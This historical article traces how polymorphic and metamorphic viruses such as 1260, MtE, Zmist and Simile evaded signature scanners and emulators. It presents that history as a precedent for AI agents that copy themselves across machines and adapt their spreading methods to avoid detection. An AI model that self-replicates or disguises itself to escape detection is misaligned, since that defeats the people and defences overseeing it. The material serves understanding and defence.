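# Polymorphic and self-modifying malware as a precedent for self-varying AI replicators

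## Viruses, worms and detection by signature

Polymorphic and self-modifying malware is malicious software that changes its own code from one copy to the next. It began to appear around 1990, when antivirus products recognised a malicious program by a fixed run of bytes inside it. A program whose bytes keep changing may contain no such run. Antivirus companies developed other ways to detect these programs, malware authors found ways around those, and both sides have continued to adapt ever since. This history is also relevant to the newer possibility of an AI agent that copies itself from machine to machine and changes as it goes. An AI agent is a language model in a loop with tools, which plans, acts, reads the results and tries again.

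### Programs, hosts and copies

A program is a list of instructions that a processor carries out one after another. Each instruction is one or more bytes, and a byte is a number from 0 to 255, which programmers usually write as two hexadecimal digits. Any program is therefore also a string of numbers that another program can read, search or copy, and both viruses and virus scanners depend on this.

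A virus is code that copies itself into other programs, called hosts. Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, put the typical size at 200 to 4,000 bytes. When an infected host is run, the virus usually runs first. In the simplest design, it finds another program to infect and then hands control to the host, which runs as normal. Many viruses also have a payload, a task other than spreading, which may wait for a trigger. The Jerusalem virus of 1987 usually infected program files, but on any Friday the 13th it deleted the programs people tried to run, according to *A Brief History of PC Viruses*, a first-hand account by Solomon, who developed an early antivirus toolkit.

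A worm is a complete program that runs without a host and spreads across network connections, leaving other programs unaltered. In *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, Souppaya and Scarfone (2013) kept viruses and worms as separate categories but warned incident responders against spending much time on the distinction, since much of the malware responders faced combined several ways of spreading. A "replicator" is anything that brings about copies of itself, so the term covers viruses, worms and self-copying AI agents.

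Fred Cohen built and demonstrated an experimental virus in 1983, as a graduate student at the University of Southern California, and his thesis adviser, Len Adleman, suggested the name. In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by altering them so that each contains "a possibly evolved copy" of it. The definition allowed for variation three years before the first polymorphic virus. It was also very broad, and Cohen accepted that a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) counts as a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. Spafford objected that Cohen's formal definition would also include text editors, and reported that no formal definition had won general acceptance. The phrase about evolution lasted better than the rest of the definition. Arnold, Chess and colleagues applied it to worms in an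 IBM patent, *Automatic immune system for computers and computer networks*, which defined worms as programs that can cause a possibly evolved version of themselves to run on the same computer or another one.

### How a signature scanner works

Cohen's paper includes a toy virus whose first line is the number 1234567. To spread, the virus picks a program file at random and reads its first line. If that line is 1234567, the file already has a copy, and the virus picks again. Otherwise it places a copy of itself at the front of the file. The mark keeps the virus from infecting the same file repeatedly, but it also makes the virus trivial to detect. Cohen's remedy was to replace the computer's "run" command with one that reads the first line of each program and refuses to start any that begins with 1234567. This check catches every copy with one comparison per program, but it stops working as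 soon as somebody shortens the mark to 123456.

Cohen proved that no procedure can correctly sort all possible programs into viruses and non-viruses. He drew a more practical conclusion from the toy example, which was that every detection scheme will miss at least one virus, even though for any particular virus there is a scheme that will detect it.

Real viruses seldom have such a convenient label, so an analyst had to find one. Arnold and colleagues described the process. The analyst converted the machine code of a captured virus into assembly language, a readable form of the same instructions, looked for passages that seemed unusual or virus-like, and noted the corresponding bytes. Those bytes became the signature, the pattern a scanner then used to recognise that virus. According to the patent, signatures were usually about 12 to 36 bytes long.

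The string has to occur in every copy of the virus and in almost no legitimate program. A harmless program that gets flagged is a false positive, and false positives can do more damage than the virus. In 1989 the Dutch police commissioned a detector for a virus called Datacrime and offered it at police stations for a dollar. It sold well but raised a number of false alarms, and the police had to recall it and issue a second version. According to Solomon, hardly anyone had the virus.

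Length is the main protection against such accidents. If the bytes in programs were random, a given 24-byte string would match at a given position about once in 6 × 10^57 tries, while a two-byte string would match once in 65,536 and so turn up by chance in most large files. Bytes in real programs are far from random, because thousands of products contain the same library code. Griffin, Schneider and colleagues, in *Automatic Generation of String Signatures for Malware Detection*, dealt with this at the antivirus company Symantec by estimating how likely each candidate string was to occur in harmless software. Their system, Hancock, used strings of 48 bytes and multiplied together the probability of each byte given the four before it:

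P(b₁…b₄₈) ≈ ∏ p(bᵢ | bᵢ₋₄ bᵢ₋₃ bᵢ₋₂ bᵢ₋₁)

Hancock derived the probabilities from counts over a large collection of harmless programs and rejected any string that scored above a threshold. IBM had used a similar model earlier with good results, but when Symantec acquired that model in the mid-1990s, it got many false positives. Symantec's engineers explained that IBM protected mainly corporate machines, whose software it could sample fairly completely, whereas home users run all sorts of software.

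Copies of a virus may differ in small ways, such as in a stored address or a counter, even when its author made no effort to vary them. Analysts handle this with wildcards, which are positions in the signature that match anything. *Body-based Signature Content Format*, part of the manual for the open-source scanner ClamAV, describes a notation for patterns such as the byte 64, then exactly four bytes of any value, then 61 61 61 61. Other symbols match half a byte or a gap of any length. Each wildcard makes the pattern more tolerant but less specific, so ClamAV requires some fixed characters on both sides of an open-ended gap. IBM's scanner tolerated variation differently, by accepting matches with a certain number of wrong bytes, which helped it catch slightly altered versions of known viruses.

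Arnold and colleagues wanted to automate the analyst's part too. Their design runs decoy programs on a machine that shows signs of infection, in the hope that the virus will infect several of them. It then compares the captured copies and keeps only the stretches of bytes that all of them share, called invariants. Because a signature is a guess about what the next copy will have in common with those already caught, the design also discards stretches that hold data, which is more likely than instructions to differ between copies.

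For viruses that were not designed to vary, the guess was nearly always right, and scanning took little computation. Until about 1990, a scanner only had to search each file for a couple of dozen strings. Solomon recalls that many vendors took their strings from the newsletter *Virus Bulletin*, from IBM's scanner, or from a competitor's product. A match also identified the particular virus, or at least its family, which matters because safely removing a virus from a host requires knowing exactly which virus it is. Almost two decades later, Griffin and colleagues wrote that signature scanning was still the dominant approach because it was efficient and produced few false positives. Symantec required a false positive rate below 0.1%.

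The main weakness of signatures is that they require a prior sample. Somebody has to be infected, notice, and send in a specimen before an analyst can extract a signature, which then has to reach everybody else. Slow distribution was once a serious problem in itself. *Method and apparatus for detecting a presence of a computer virus*, a patent on detection without prior samples, gives the delay as several months before a substantial fraction of customers had the update. By the time of the Hancock work, Symantec was shipping signatures several dozen times a day to hundreds of millions of users. This greatly shortened the delay, but signatures still could not detect a virus that nobody had yet caught.

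The most brittle kind of signature is the file hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number that almost certainly changes if the file does. A scanner can compute the hash of each file and look it up in a list of hashes of known malware. No analyst has to choose a string, and a false match is extremely unlikely. But ClamAV's manual page *File hash signatures* warns that the signature stops matching once a single byte of the file changes, so the method suits only malware that never varies. Griffin and colleagues found that a hash signature typically covered one file, whereas a well-chosen string could cover many.

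Symantec saw more than a million distinct malware samples in 2008, more than in all previous years combined. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* (2025) reported an average of 500,000 malicious files a day, most of them presumably neither viruses nor worms. If every file were new and needed its own 16-byte hash, the signature list would grow by roughly three gigabytes a year.

Current scanners still rely on signatures, but their maintainers have to remove old ones. According to ClamAV (2025), its signature set had "grown without bound" since 2002, until distribution became a significant expense and some servers lacked the resources to scan with it. In December 2025 the maintainers retired signatures that had stopped producing matches in their data, which cut the main database from 163 megabytes to about 85 and the daily one from 62 to about 22. They promised to restore any signature whose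 target reappeared. Even malware that never changes can therefore, in principle, evade a scanner that once recognised it, if it disappears for long enough that its signature is retired.

### One function, many forms

Signature scanning checks a program's bytes, but different bytes can produce the same behavior. For example, a program that needs the number 4 can compute 3 + 1 or 6 − 2. The rest of the program behaves the same either way, but the instructions and their bytes differ, so a signature taken from the first version will miss the second. A program with twenty such steps, each with two interchangeable forms, has 2^20 versions, a little over a million. Cohen noted that an author can also insert extra statements between the necessary ones. The result is still the same virus as long as the additions finish running and leave the virus's own data alone. He concluded that the number of possible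 variations on a single virus is very large.

Cascade, which a German programmer wrote in 1987, was one of the first viruses to change the look of most of its code. It was named after its payload, which made the letters on the screen fall to the bottom. Most of the virus was encrypted, but it began with a short unencrypted routine, the decryptor, which ran first and decrypted the rest so that it could run. Arnold and colleagues describe the general design, in which the virus encrypts its body with a randomly chosen key each time it copies itself, so that two copies of the same body look unrelated on disk.

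The decryptor itself cannot be encrypted, because the processor has to execute it directly. In Cascade it was also the same in every copy, so scanners searched for the decryptor and ignored the body. Solomon says that encryption restricted the choice of search string to the first couple of dozen bytes, which was still enough. He adds that the reason Cascade's author used encryption was never clear, though it did make infected files harder to repair. In *Hunting For Metamorphic*, a later Symantec paper, Ször and Ferrie judged that the decryptors of such viruses are usually distinctive enough for detection, but that the match is no longer exact, since two different viruses can share a decryptor. The repair program has to decrypt the body to identify the variant.

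Cascade spread widely anyway. After an outbreak at an IBM site in Belgium in 1988, the company had to tell customers that they might have caught the virus there, and by Solomon's account IBM took viruses very seriously from then on. Encryption contributed little to Cascade's spread, since hardly anyone was running a scanner yet. The obvious next step was to vary the decryptor as well, which Mark Washburn did in 1990 with a virus called 1260.

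### Appearance, function and method

A replicator can change its appearance, its function, or its choice of method. Its appearance is its bytes, which change when 6 − 2 replaces 3 + 1 or when the same body is encrypted with a new key. Its function is what it does when it runs in given circumstances. The function of the Cascade virus changed once, by hand. The author had meant the virus to spare IBM's own computers, but the check for them did not work. A second version, three bytes longer, was meant to correct the check but also failed.

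A replicator's method is the route it takes to its next host. Of two viruses from 1987, Jerusalem spread through program files and Stoned spread through the boot sector of floppy disks. Each virus's author chose the route, and every copy used it. Some later malware carries a list of routes and tries them in turn. The route then varies from machine to machine, but the list is as fixed as the rest of the code.

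This kind of change is scripted variation, in which the malware's author fixes the set of possible transformations in advance. It can produce an enormous number of different-looking copies without making any of them better at spreading in its environment. Adaptation is change that responds to the environment and improves the replicator's success there. An AI agent could in principle adapt its method by reading an error message, dropping the approach that failed, and writing another that nobody had specified in advance.

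Signatures identify malware by how its code looks, and since 1990 virus writers and defenders have mostly competed over appearance. It is uncertain how far that experience applies to a replicator that chooses its own methods, and whether such a replicator would still have a constant part that defenders could search for, like Cascade's decryptor.

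## Polymorphic viruses, which change only their decryptor

Like Cascade, a polymorphic virus encrypts its body, but it writes a new decryptor for each copy. The body itself stays the same but is encrypted differently each time. Bontchev (1992), in *Possible Virus Attacks Against Integrity Programs and How to Prevent Them*, concluded that no simple sequence of bytes is common to all files infected by such a virus. Signatures with wildcards still caught some polymorphic viruses but missed a growing number.

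### Encrypted, oligomorphic and polymorphic viruses

Encrypted viruses differ in how many decryptors they can produce. Cascade had only one. An oligomorphic virus, from the Greek for "few forms", has a few. The standard example is Win95/Memorial, which could build 96 different decryptor patterns.

Ször and Ferrie considered it possible but impractical to write a signature for each of the 96 decryptors, and most products instead decrypted the body and looked for a signature there. Even so, some of the products they tested missed some copies of Memorial, because finding every form requires a close manual study of the routine that generates them. The risk of missing a form is greatest with "slow" viruses, which rarely change their decryptor. An analyst who infects a hundred test files in one afternoon may get the same decryptor every time and conclude that there is only one.

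A polymorphic virus has far too many decryptors for anyone to list. The difference between a virus with few decryptors and one with many is a matter of degree, but Ször and Ferrie drew a sharper line between polymorphic viruses and metamorphic ones, which rewrite their whole bodies. They classed a virus as polymorphic only if an observer could take a snapshot of its complete decrypted body at some moment while it runs, which is never possible with a metamorphic virus.

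### One generation

The part of the virus that writes new decryptors is the mutation engine. It travels inside the body, so the encryption hides it along with everything else. Nachenberg (1997), in *Computer Virus-Antivirus Coevolution*, described how such a virus makes a copy of itself:

1. Somebody runs an infected program. The decryptor runs first, restores the body in memory and hands control to it.
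2. The body finds another program to infect and calls the engine.
3. The engine writes a new decryptor, together with an encryption routine that matches it.
4. The encryption routine scrambles a copy of the body, engine included.
5. The virus attaches the new decryptor and the scrambled body to the target program.

*A Discussion of Polymorphism* (Watson, 1992) points out that the encryption routine is then no longer needed and is not included in the copy. Only the decryptor therefore needs to be disguised. Parent and child may have almost no bytes in common on disk, but their bodies are identical in memory after decryption.

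Unlike biological mutation, the engine makes only changes that leave the decryptor's function intact. Organisms can tolerate mostly harmful mutations because they have so many offspring, but Nachenberg observed that if a virus changed its own bytes at random, most of its offspring would crash the host program, which would stop the virus from spreading and alert the user. The engine is hard to program because its output has to look random and still decrypt correctly every time. Nachenberg judged most engines to be far more complex than the viruses that carried them.

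### 1260 and the arithmetic of variation

Mark Washburn's 1260 was the first polymorphic virus. Accounts date it to 1989 or 1990, and Fridrik Skulason dissected it in the March 1990 issue of Virus Bulletin. Flip, which The Christian Science Monitor's *New Computer Viruses* (1992) called the first polymorphic virus, did not appear until July 1990. Washburn based 1260 on a version of the Vienna virus whose code had appeared in a book on viruses. The virus is named for the 1,260 bytes it added to each infected file.

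The decryptor of the 1260 virus had eight working instructions. The virus scattered a random number of other instructions among them that had no effect on the decryption, and it could reorder the working instructions where order did not matter. Skulason found that the longest run of bytes present in every infected file was three bytes, too short for a signature.

A rough count shows how quickly such choices multiply. Eight instructions have seven gaps between them. Suppose that each gap holds either nothing or one of five idle instructions, which makes six options per gap:

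6⁷ = 279,936

If three of the working instructions can come in any order (3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways) and another two can change places (2 ways), the total is

279,936 × 6 × 2 = 3,359,232

The decryptor also contains a key. A two-byte key has 65,536 possible values, which brings the number of different decryptors to about 220 billion. The real virus could put several idle instructions into one gap, so it had even more possible decryptors. Nachenberg estimated that the more complex engines could produce "billions of billions of billions" of decryptors, or about 10²⁷. Ninety independent two-way choices are enough to produce that many.

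The defender's task is easier than these totals suggest. Each new part multiplies the number of possible decryptors but adds only one entry to the list of parts a detection program needs. In the example, a program given the eight working instructions, the five idle ones and the permitted changes of order can recognise all 220 billion decryptors. Skulason proposed something similar for 1260. Every infected file began with a jump to a point exactly 1,260 bytes before its end, and the same eight instructions always occurred, in some order, within the first 39 bytes of the virus. A short program could test for both features because they were present in every copy, even though neither was a fixed string.

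Many companies could not write such a program. According to *1990 The Game Gets More Complex*, a chapter in a history from Solomon's antivirus company, vendors that borrowed their search strings had none to borrow for these viruses. Some products still could not detect Washburn's viruses two years after he published them. The chapter gives the longest usable string as two bytes for the first few viruses, where Skulason had found three, and one byte for a later virus, V2P6. False alarms also increased, because a test loose enough to accept every possible V2P6 decryptor was much more likely than a 24-byte string to accept an innocent program.

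Washburn also released his source code, and the antivirus companies expected imitators. Many virus authors adopted the idea, but apparently nobody used the code.

### The Mutation Engine

Writing an engine took skill that most virus authors lacked. A Bulgarian who called himself Dark Avenger removed that obstacle by distributing an engine as a module that other people could link into their viruses. Sources date the Mutation Engine, or MtE, to 1991 or to January 1992. It took up about two kilobytes and came with instructions and a simple demonstration virus. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bulgarian `Dark Avenger' Part of East-Bloc Legacy*, the package also listed a telephone number for technical support, but nobody answered it. Dark Avenger told a British magazine that the engine was "far from perfect" but good enough to show the idea.

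Yetiser (1992), in *MtE (Mutation Engine) Review*, analyzed the engine and described where its variety came from. A decryptor tracks its position in the encrypted body with a register, one of the processor's small storage slots. Four registers can hold the position, four can hold the value being decrypted, and there are at least three ways to move to the next position. That gives 45 combinations, because one register is on both lists and cannot do both jobs at once. The engine also varied the decryptor's length, put a long run of redundant instructions in front of it and scattered more throughout. Yetiser concluded that no string would work as a signature, with or without wildcards.

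The engine's decryptors still fell into four types, which made up 91%, 2%, 1.5% and 5.5% of the samples Yetiser sorted. The last type decrypted nothing and left the virus unencrypted. Three detection routines and one ordinary signature, taken from the engine's own code, detected all four types.

### Why missing a few percent mattered

Vesselin Bontchev tested scanners against the engine at the University of Hamburg. Ször and Ferrie later recalled that most of them missed some of the infected files, occasionally as many as 10%. Watson passed on preliminary figures from May 1992 for Fear, a virus that used the engine. McAfee's Scan missed 0.04% of the copies, F-Prot 0.14%, and Dr Solomon's FindVirus 7.86%. Less than two weeks earlier, The Christian Science Monitor had quoted Solomon as saying "The Mutation Engine is not a threat". *1992 Michelangelo*, his company's account of that year, says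 that the better laboratories first rushed out a detector that found between 90% and 99% of copies, then one that found them all. FindVirus's result fits the first stage, which may explain its higher miss rate.

For ordinary software, 92% might be a respectable score. Bontchev regarded anything below 100% as almost a complete failure, because a single missed copy can infect the whole machine again. Ször and Ferrie described how the damage accumulates. Suppose that a virus infects every program on a computer and the scanner recognises 90% of the copies. The owner replaces those files from backups and leaves the other 10%, which seem clean. The virus in them then infects the restored files, and the scanner misses a tenth of the new copies too. If this happens n times, the share of files with an infection that the scanner cannot see is

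1 − 0.9ⁿ

which is 65% after ten rounds and 90% after twenty-two. Eventually every program on the machine is infected and the scanner reports nothing at all. The model assumes that the owner keeps restoring files without ever asking where the virus comes from, but an owner who trusted the scanner would have had little reason to ask.

Yetiser tested two scanners, Scan and F-Prot, on 1,000 files infected with Dedicated and 1,000 infected with Pogue. Both found every copy of Dedicated. With Pogue, F-Prot missed three copies, all with the decryptor type that made up only 1.5% of the output, and Yetiser guessed that F-Prot had no routine for that type. Both products also misnamed about 6% of the Pogue files because they mistook the unencrypted copies for other viruses. F-Prot's fast scanning mode missed every copy. Yetiser's own detector scored 100% on both viruses, but Yetiser had developed it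 by studying the same two.

A test of this kind could not prove that a scanner was perfect. A participant in a November 1992 online discussion made this point, and Bontchev agreed in a message quoted in *SCAN 95b doesn't find MtE in EXE files (PC)* (Stolz, 1992). For example, a scanner that misses 0.04% of copies has about a two-in-three chance of detecting all of 1,000 random samples. To be certain that a scanner was perfect, a researcher would have to understand the engine well enough to know everything it could produce.

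Bontchev and Yetiser advised users to rely less on scanners. They preferred integrity checkers, programs that record a checksum of every file and report any file that later changes. A virus has to alter its host however well it is disguised, so a checker could detect most polymorphic viruses as soon as they spread. But a checker reports an infection only after it has happened, and it also raises a false alarm whenever someone updates a program.

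### One engine, one signature

Far fewer viruses used the Mutation Engine than people had feared. Yetiser had predicted that keeping up with many engines would be harder than keeping up with new signatures, and antivirus companies expected many viruses to be built on the Mutation Engine. *1992 Michelangelo* counts only one or two dozen such viruses, and an introduction added to a later copy of Yetiser's report gives 33.

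The reason was that the engine itself had become an invariant. Every virus that used it produced decryptors from the same set and carried the same two kilobytes of engine code in its body. Once a company could recognise the engine's output, it could detect every virus that used the engine, including those that nobody had written yet. Joe Wells, a researcher at the antivirus firm Certus, keyed his detection on the engine rather than on any particular virus. Virus authors soon saw that linking in the Mutation Engine hid a new virus from old signatures but made it detectable on the day of its release by any scanner that already recognised the engine. Without the engine, the same virus would have been safe from detection until an analyst obtained a sample.

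An author who wanted to avoid this had to write a new engine, and several did. Masud Khafir, a Dutch virus writer who had already used Dark Avenger's Mutation Engine in Pogue, wrote the Trident Polymorphic Engine, which F-Secure's *TridenT Polymorphic Engine* dates to 1992. *1993 Polymorphics and Engines*, the next chapter of the Solomon company's history, describes it as much harder to detect reliably than the Mutation Engine, and very hard to detect without false alarms. The same chapter lists the Nuke Encryption Device and Dark Angel's Multiple Encryptor, and reports that another member of Khafir's group fitted an entire polymorphic virus into 444 bytes.

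Companies had to start their analysis again for each new engine, and some fell behind. In *Comparative Review*, a scanner test from the mid-1990s, the InocuLAN scanner could recognise the Mutation Engine but detected only 12.6% of the polymorphic samples, missing nearly all of the newer and more complex ones. The commercial version of IBM's scanner detected 99.6% of the samples in the standard set but only 55.1% of the polymorphic ones.

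### Letting the virus decrypt itself

Until the mid-1990s, antivirus researchers usually responded to a difficult engine by writing a detection program by hand, which checked the start of each file for the kinds of instructions the engine generated. Nachenberg, who worked at Symantec, noted that each program required thorough analysis by a trained researcher, slowed the scanner down, and was prone to error because some decryptors looked much like legitimate code.

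Another approach, called "x-raying", ignored the decryptor and attacked the encryption. Since the analyst already knows the decrypted body, a scanner can try several simple encryption methods on the suspect bytes and check whether that body appears. This often worked on viruses like Cascade because their encryption was weak. Engine authors could make x-raying harder by varying the encryption method as well as the key, which Watson described as the second purpose of polymorphism.

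The more general solution, generic decryption, used the virus's own decryptor, which has to work, however strange it looks, or the virus cannot run. Several companies had built generic decryption into their products in the two years before Nachenberg's article. It has three components: an emulator, an ordinary signature scanner and a control module. The emulator is a simulated processor with its own simulated memory, so nothing a program does there affects the real computer.

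The scanner loads the suspect file into the emulator and runs it from its first instruction, as a real machine would. In an infected file, that instruction usually belongs to the decryptor or leads to it. The decryptor then writes the decrypted body into the simulated memory. At regular intervals, the control module has the signature scanner search the areas of memory that the program has changed. When enough of the body has appeared, a signature matches, as it would for an unencrypted virus.

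The scanner does not need the key, the encryption method or any details of the engine. Because it compares the constant body, it can use a long, specific signature, so false positives are rare and a match identifies the strain of the virus. Nachenberg estimated that this cut the time a researcher needed to add detection for a new polymorphic virus from days or months to minutes or hours. The virus's author might have spent weeks or months on the engine.

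### When to stop

Clean files, which are most files on most computers, make it hard to determine when to stop the emulator. On an infected file, the control module could let the emulator run until a signature matched, but a clean file never produces a match. The module therefore has to determine whether a program could still decrypt itself and release a virus. Nachenberg compared this with the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can determine in every case whether another program will ever finish.

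In practice, how long a scanner emulates each program depends on how much time users will tolerate. Nachenberg thought that five minutes of emulation per program would expose almost all polymorphic viruses but would make the product far too slow. When Virus Bulletin (1997) compared scanners that January, it ran each one over 5,500 clean programs to measure its speed and count false positives. At five minutes per program, this test would have taken 19 days per scanner. A scanner that stopped emulating after 15 instructions would be fast but would miss viruses whose decryptors had not yet done anything recognisable. Antivirus researchers had no agreed solution, and each product used its own rules.

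Virus authors exploited the limit. 1260 had used idle instructions to break up signatures, but a long enough stretch of them could also make the control module give up before decryption began. Some later viruses wrapped the body in several layers of encryption. Win32/Crypto had to search for its own key by brute force each time it ran, which also made emulation take longer. Other viruses took control deep inside the host program, where an emulator starting from the first instruction might not reach them in time.

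Another countermove exploited imperfections in the emulation. Nachenberg described a decryptor with instructions specific to the 80286, an older Intel processor. An emulator that imitated the newer 80486 might fail to run it correctly and so never expose the virus's body. Emulating every file once for each type of processor would have meant about 20 runs per file, which no user would accept. However, the virus could no longer run on a real 80486 either. A company could go back to hand-written detection for a handful of such viruses, but Nachenberg warned that this would become unmanageable if there were many.

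There never seem to have been enough of them to defeat the method. Nachenberg declared the polymorphic problem "under control" in 1997. He worked for a company that sold scanners, so he had an interest in saying so, but later events mostly support his claim. As 32-bit Windows replaced DOS, virus authors had to learn a new system and rebuild their engines. Win95/Marburg and Win95/HPS, in 1998, were the first viruses with true 32-bit polymorphic engines. By then most scanners already had an emulator that could run 32-bit Windows programs, and a virus's decrypted body was still the same in every copy. Some of the new engines were also less random than their authors intended, and Ször and Ferrie found that a single string with wildcards could occasionally detect every copy.

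By the time Ször and Ferrie wrote, most of their colleagues considered polymorphic viruses boring. The scanners that survived the DOS years could deal with nearly all of them, because a polymorphic virus has to restore the same body every time it runs. Virus writers who still wanted to defeat scanners turned to viruses with no constant body.

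## Metamorphic viruses, which rewrite their whole body

Generic decryption fails against a metamorphic virus because, by Ször and Ferrie's snapshot test, an analyst can't capture a body shared by other copies at any point in its run. Igor Muttik, another antivirus researcher, called these viruses "body-polymorphics" because they vary their whole body, whereas a polymorphic virus varies only its decryptor. Their data has to change as well, since a file name or message that stayed the same in every copy would serve as a signature. The more thorough metamorphic viruses therefore store no such text and use instructions to assemble it when they need it.

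A virus can rewrite its whole body in two ways, according to *Read the Transcript* (Ferrie, 2013). It can take apart its own machine code, discard the filler left over from earlier rewriting, simplify what remains and alter it again. Or it can carry its own source code, or some other simple form of itself, and generate each new copy from that.

### What changes and what stays the same

The simplest metamorphic viruses left much of their code unchanged. Win95/Regswap, written by Vecna in December 1998, changed only the registers it used. *Metamorphic Virus* (Konstantinou, 2008) compares two generations of it. An instruction that fetches a value from memory appears as the byte 5A in one and 58 in the other. Only the second half of the byte depends on the register, so a signature with half-byte wildcards matches both. The order of the instructions and most of the numbers in them also stayed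 the same.

Other viruses changed the order of their routines, the blocks of instructions that each do one job. BadBoy, a DOS virus, had eight routines. Any of the eight could come first, any of the remaining seven second, and so on, which gives

8! = 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 40,320

possible orders. Win32/Ghost, which researchers discovered in May 2000, had ten routines and therefore 10! = 3,628,800 orders. Search strings could still detect both viruses, because reordering moves the routines without altering what is inside them. A string from the middle of one routine occurs in all 3,628,800 versions of Ghost. The scanner only has to look for it throughout the virus and not at a fixed position. An analyst could also capture each of the ten routines intact, so Ghost is metamorphic only in a loose sense.

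Win95/Zperm appeared a month after Ghost and was much harder to detect, because the pieces it moved could be as small as a single instruction. It scattered its instructions and linked them with jumps so that they still ran in the original order. It also added and removed filler, and sometimes replaced an instruction with an equivalent one. For example, a program can set a register to zero by subtracting the register from itself, or by a logical operation with a different byte code. Ször and Ferrie put the number of possible forms at n! or more, where n is the number of essential instructions, so twenty instructions allow at least 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, forms. The size of the pieces mattered more than the number of arrangements. Each of Ghost's routines was long enough to contain a signature, whereas a single instruction is only a few bytes and occurs in many harmless programs. Ször and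 Ferrie concluded that no search string could detect Zperm, either in a file or in memory.

In Win32/Evol, from July 2000, even the distinctive numbers changed, so a signature based on them would have detected nothing after the third generation. According to OpenRCE, a reverse-engineering website, Symantec considered Evol the first virus with a "true" 32-bit metamorphic engine. Lakhotia, Kapoor and Uday (2005), in *Are Metamorphic Viruses Really Invincible?*, examined its rules, which replaced one instruction at a time. Some rules always produced the same replacement, while others had several possible replacements. One rule turned a single instruction for copying a byte into six instructions with the same effect.

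These replacements always made the code longer. If each generation were 50% longer than its parent, the tenth would be almost 58 times as long as the original. An engine meant to run indefinitely therefore also has to be able to shorten its code.

### Apparition, Zmist and Simile

Win32/Apparition was the first known 32-bit virus to change its appearance without a polymorphic decryptor. It avoided much of the difficulty of rewriting machine code by changing its source code instead. Whenever it found a compiler on the machine, it added junk code to its source, or removed some, and compiled the result into a new program. Few Windows users had a compiler, but Ször and Ferrie thought the method would be more dangerous on Linux, where one was often part of the standard installation.

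Win95/Zmist came out in early 2001. Its author, a Russian who called himself Zombie, had also written Zperm. Most viruses attach themselves to a host in one block. Ferrie and Ször described in Virus Bulletin (2001) how Zmist instead broke the host down into individual instructions, moved some of them aside, put its own code in the gaps and rebuilt the program. Each insertion shifted the code after it, so the engine had to correct every jump and address that pointed past the insertion. A corrected jump sometimes took up more bytes than before, which shifted the code again and required more corrections, but this process always ended.

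Zmist needed 32 megabytes of working memory to do this, and it did not try to infect anything on a machine with less than 16 megabytes installed. It skipped any file in which it could not tell instructions from data. Ferrie and Ször saw no crashes in their tests, which they said nobody had expected, including Zombie. However, because the virus sat at a random place in the host, the host might never reach it, and the virus would then never run.

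The most complex of these viruses was Win32/Simile. A writer known as The Mental Driller released it in March 2002 in the magazine of 29A, a group of virus writers. Perriot, Ferrie and Ször (2002), in *Striking Similarities*, estimated that its source code ran to about 14,000 lines, of which the metamorphic engine took up 90%. The remaining 1,400 or so lines found files, infected them and displayed a message on certain dates.

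Simile's engine translated the virus into a processor-independent intermediate language. It then removed the redundant instructions that earlier generations had added, rearranged what was left, added new redundant instructions, and translated the result back into machine code. Removing the old redundant instructions let the virus shrink as well as grow, which most earlier metamorphic viruses could not do.

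Perriot and colleagues found that Simile accidentally destroyed some of the files it tried to infect, and blamed the virus's extreme complexity. Someone else made a variant meant to display a different message, but understood the code so poorly that the message rarely appeared correctly.

### An engine that has to read its own output

A polymorphic engine only has to write decryptors, and it builds them from its own stock of parts without analyzing those that earlier copies wrote. A metamorphic engine that works on machine code has to analyze the previous generation's code before it can write the next. In the first part of their article, Lakhotia and colleagues (2004) divided this work into three stages: separating the code into instructions, working out its structure, and transforming it. When the new copy runs, the output of the last stage becomes the input of the first.

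They called this loop the "Achilles' heel" of a metamorphic virus, because a disguise that prevents a scanner from analysing the code may also prevent the virus from analysing itself. *The Design Space of Metamorphic Malware* (Walenstein, Mathur and colleagues, 2007) gives an example. The simplest way to disassemble a program is to decode its instructions in order from the beginning. A virus author can defeat this method by inserting junk bytes and a jump over them, since a disassembler that decodes the junk will misread what follows. But then the virus can't use the simple method on its own code either, so its author has to write a better disassembler and include it in the virus.

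The author can also leave hints in the code. A virus called Miss Lexotan carried notes on which registers were free at each point, so its engine did not need a long analysis to find them. However, a scanner can search for notes that always have the same form, and varying the form requires extra code to change the notes and read them back. Evol's author instead kept the virus simple. Evol used no jumps whose destination was known only at run time, because its engine could not have rewritten them correctly, and the engine stopped if it reached an instruction outside the limited range it could process. These restrictions also made Evol easier for antivirus companies to analyse.

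The engines were therefore large. Benny, another member of 29A, wrote that the smallest were about 20 kilobytes, according to Konstantinou. Dark Avenger's Mutation Engine was about two kilobytes. A metamorphic engine also has to rewrite itself, so every feature an author adds to it gives it more code to rewrite.

Metamorphic viruses could also be very slow. JS/Transcript, the JavaScript virus that Ferrie analysed in 2013, sometimes took more than five minutes to produce a new version of itself, and the program the user had opened did not start until the virus had finished. Even the smallest infected file was probably larger than a megabyte. Transcript saved time by making one new version per run and putting it into every file it infected. Zmist rearranged its body only once per machine. This made it hard for analysts to collect many different versions of either virus, as with the "slow" viruses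 that rarely changed their decryptor.

Bugs were another consequence. Walenstein and colleagues described metamorphic engines up to 2007 as "complex and buggy", and noted that most of the people who wrote them were self-taught. Ordinary programmers can test the program they release, but a metamorphic virus writer also has to make sure that the virus's descendants work, in forms nobody has seen yet. Perriot and colleagues remarked that obfuscated code is hard for its writer to debug, as well as hard for researchers to analyse.

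### Detection without a constant body

Antivirus companies had to write detection programs for the more thorough metamorphic viruses, as they had for the early polymorphic ones, a method called algorithmic detection. Ferrie and Ször wrote in 2001 that some researchers had dismissed this method a few years earlier. They predicted that scanners would have no future unless their databases could deliver such programs along with ordinary signatures. Users of a product that could not do this might wait weeks or months for a new version of the scanner.

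In principle, perfect detection requires a program that can recover the virus's essential instructions from any copy. Many products used shortcuts, such as checking the shape of the file. When Zmist infected a program with an encrypted copy of itself, it made the program's data area at least 32 kilobytes larger in memory but left its size on disk unchanged. A scanner can measure that difference without examining any code. But a harmless compressed program may have the same shape, because it also needs room in memory to unpack itself. Zmist marked infected files with a letter Z in a little-used field, and also checking for that mark reduces false positives but cannot eliminate them. The shape check also misses the copies that Zmist left unencrypted, about one in ten, so it would fail Bontchev's standard for detecting polymorphic viruses.

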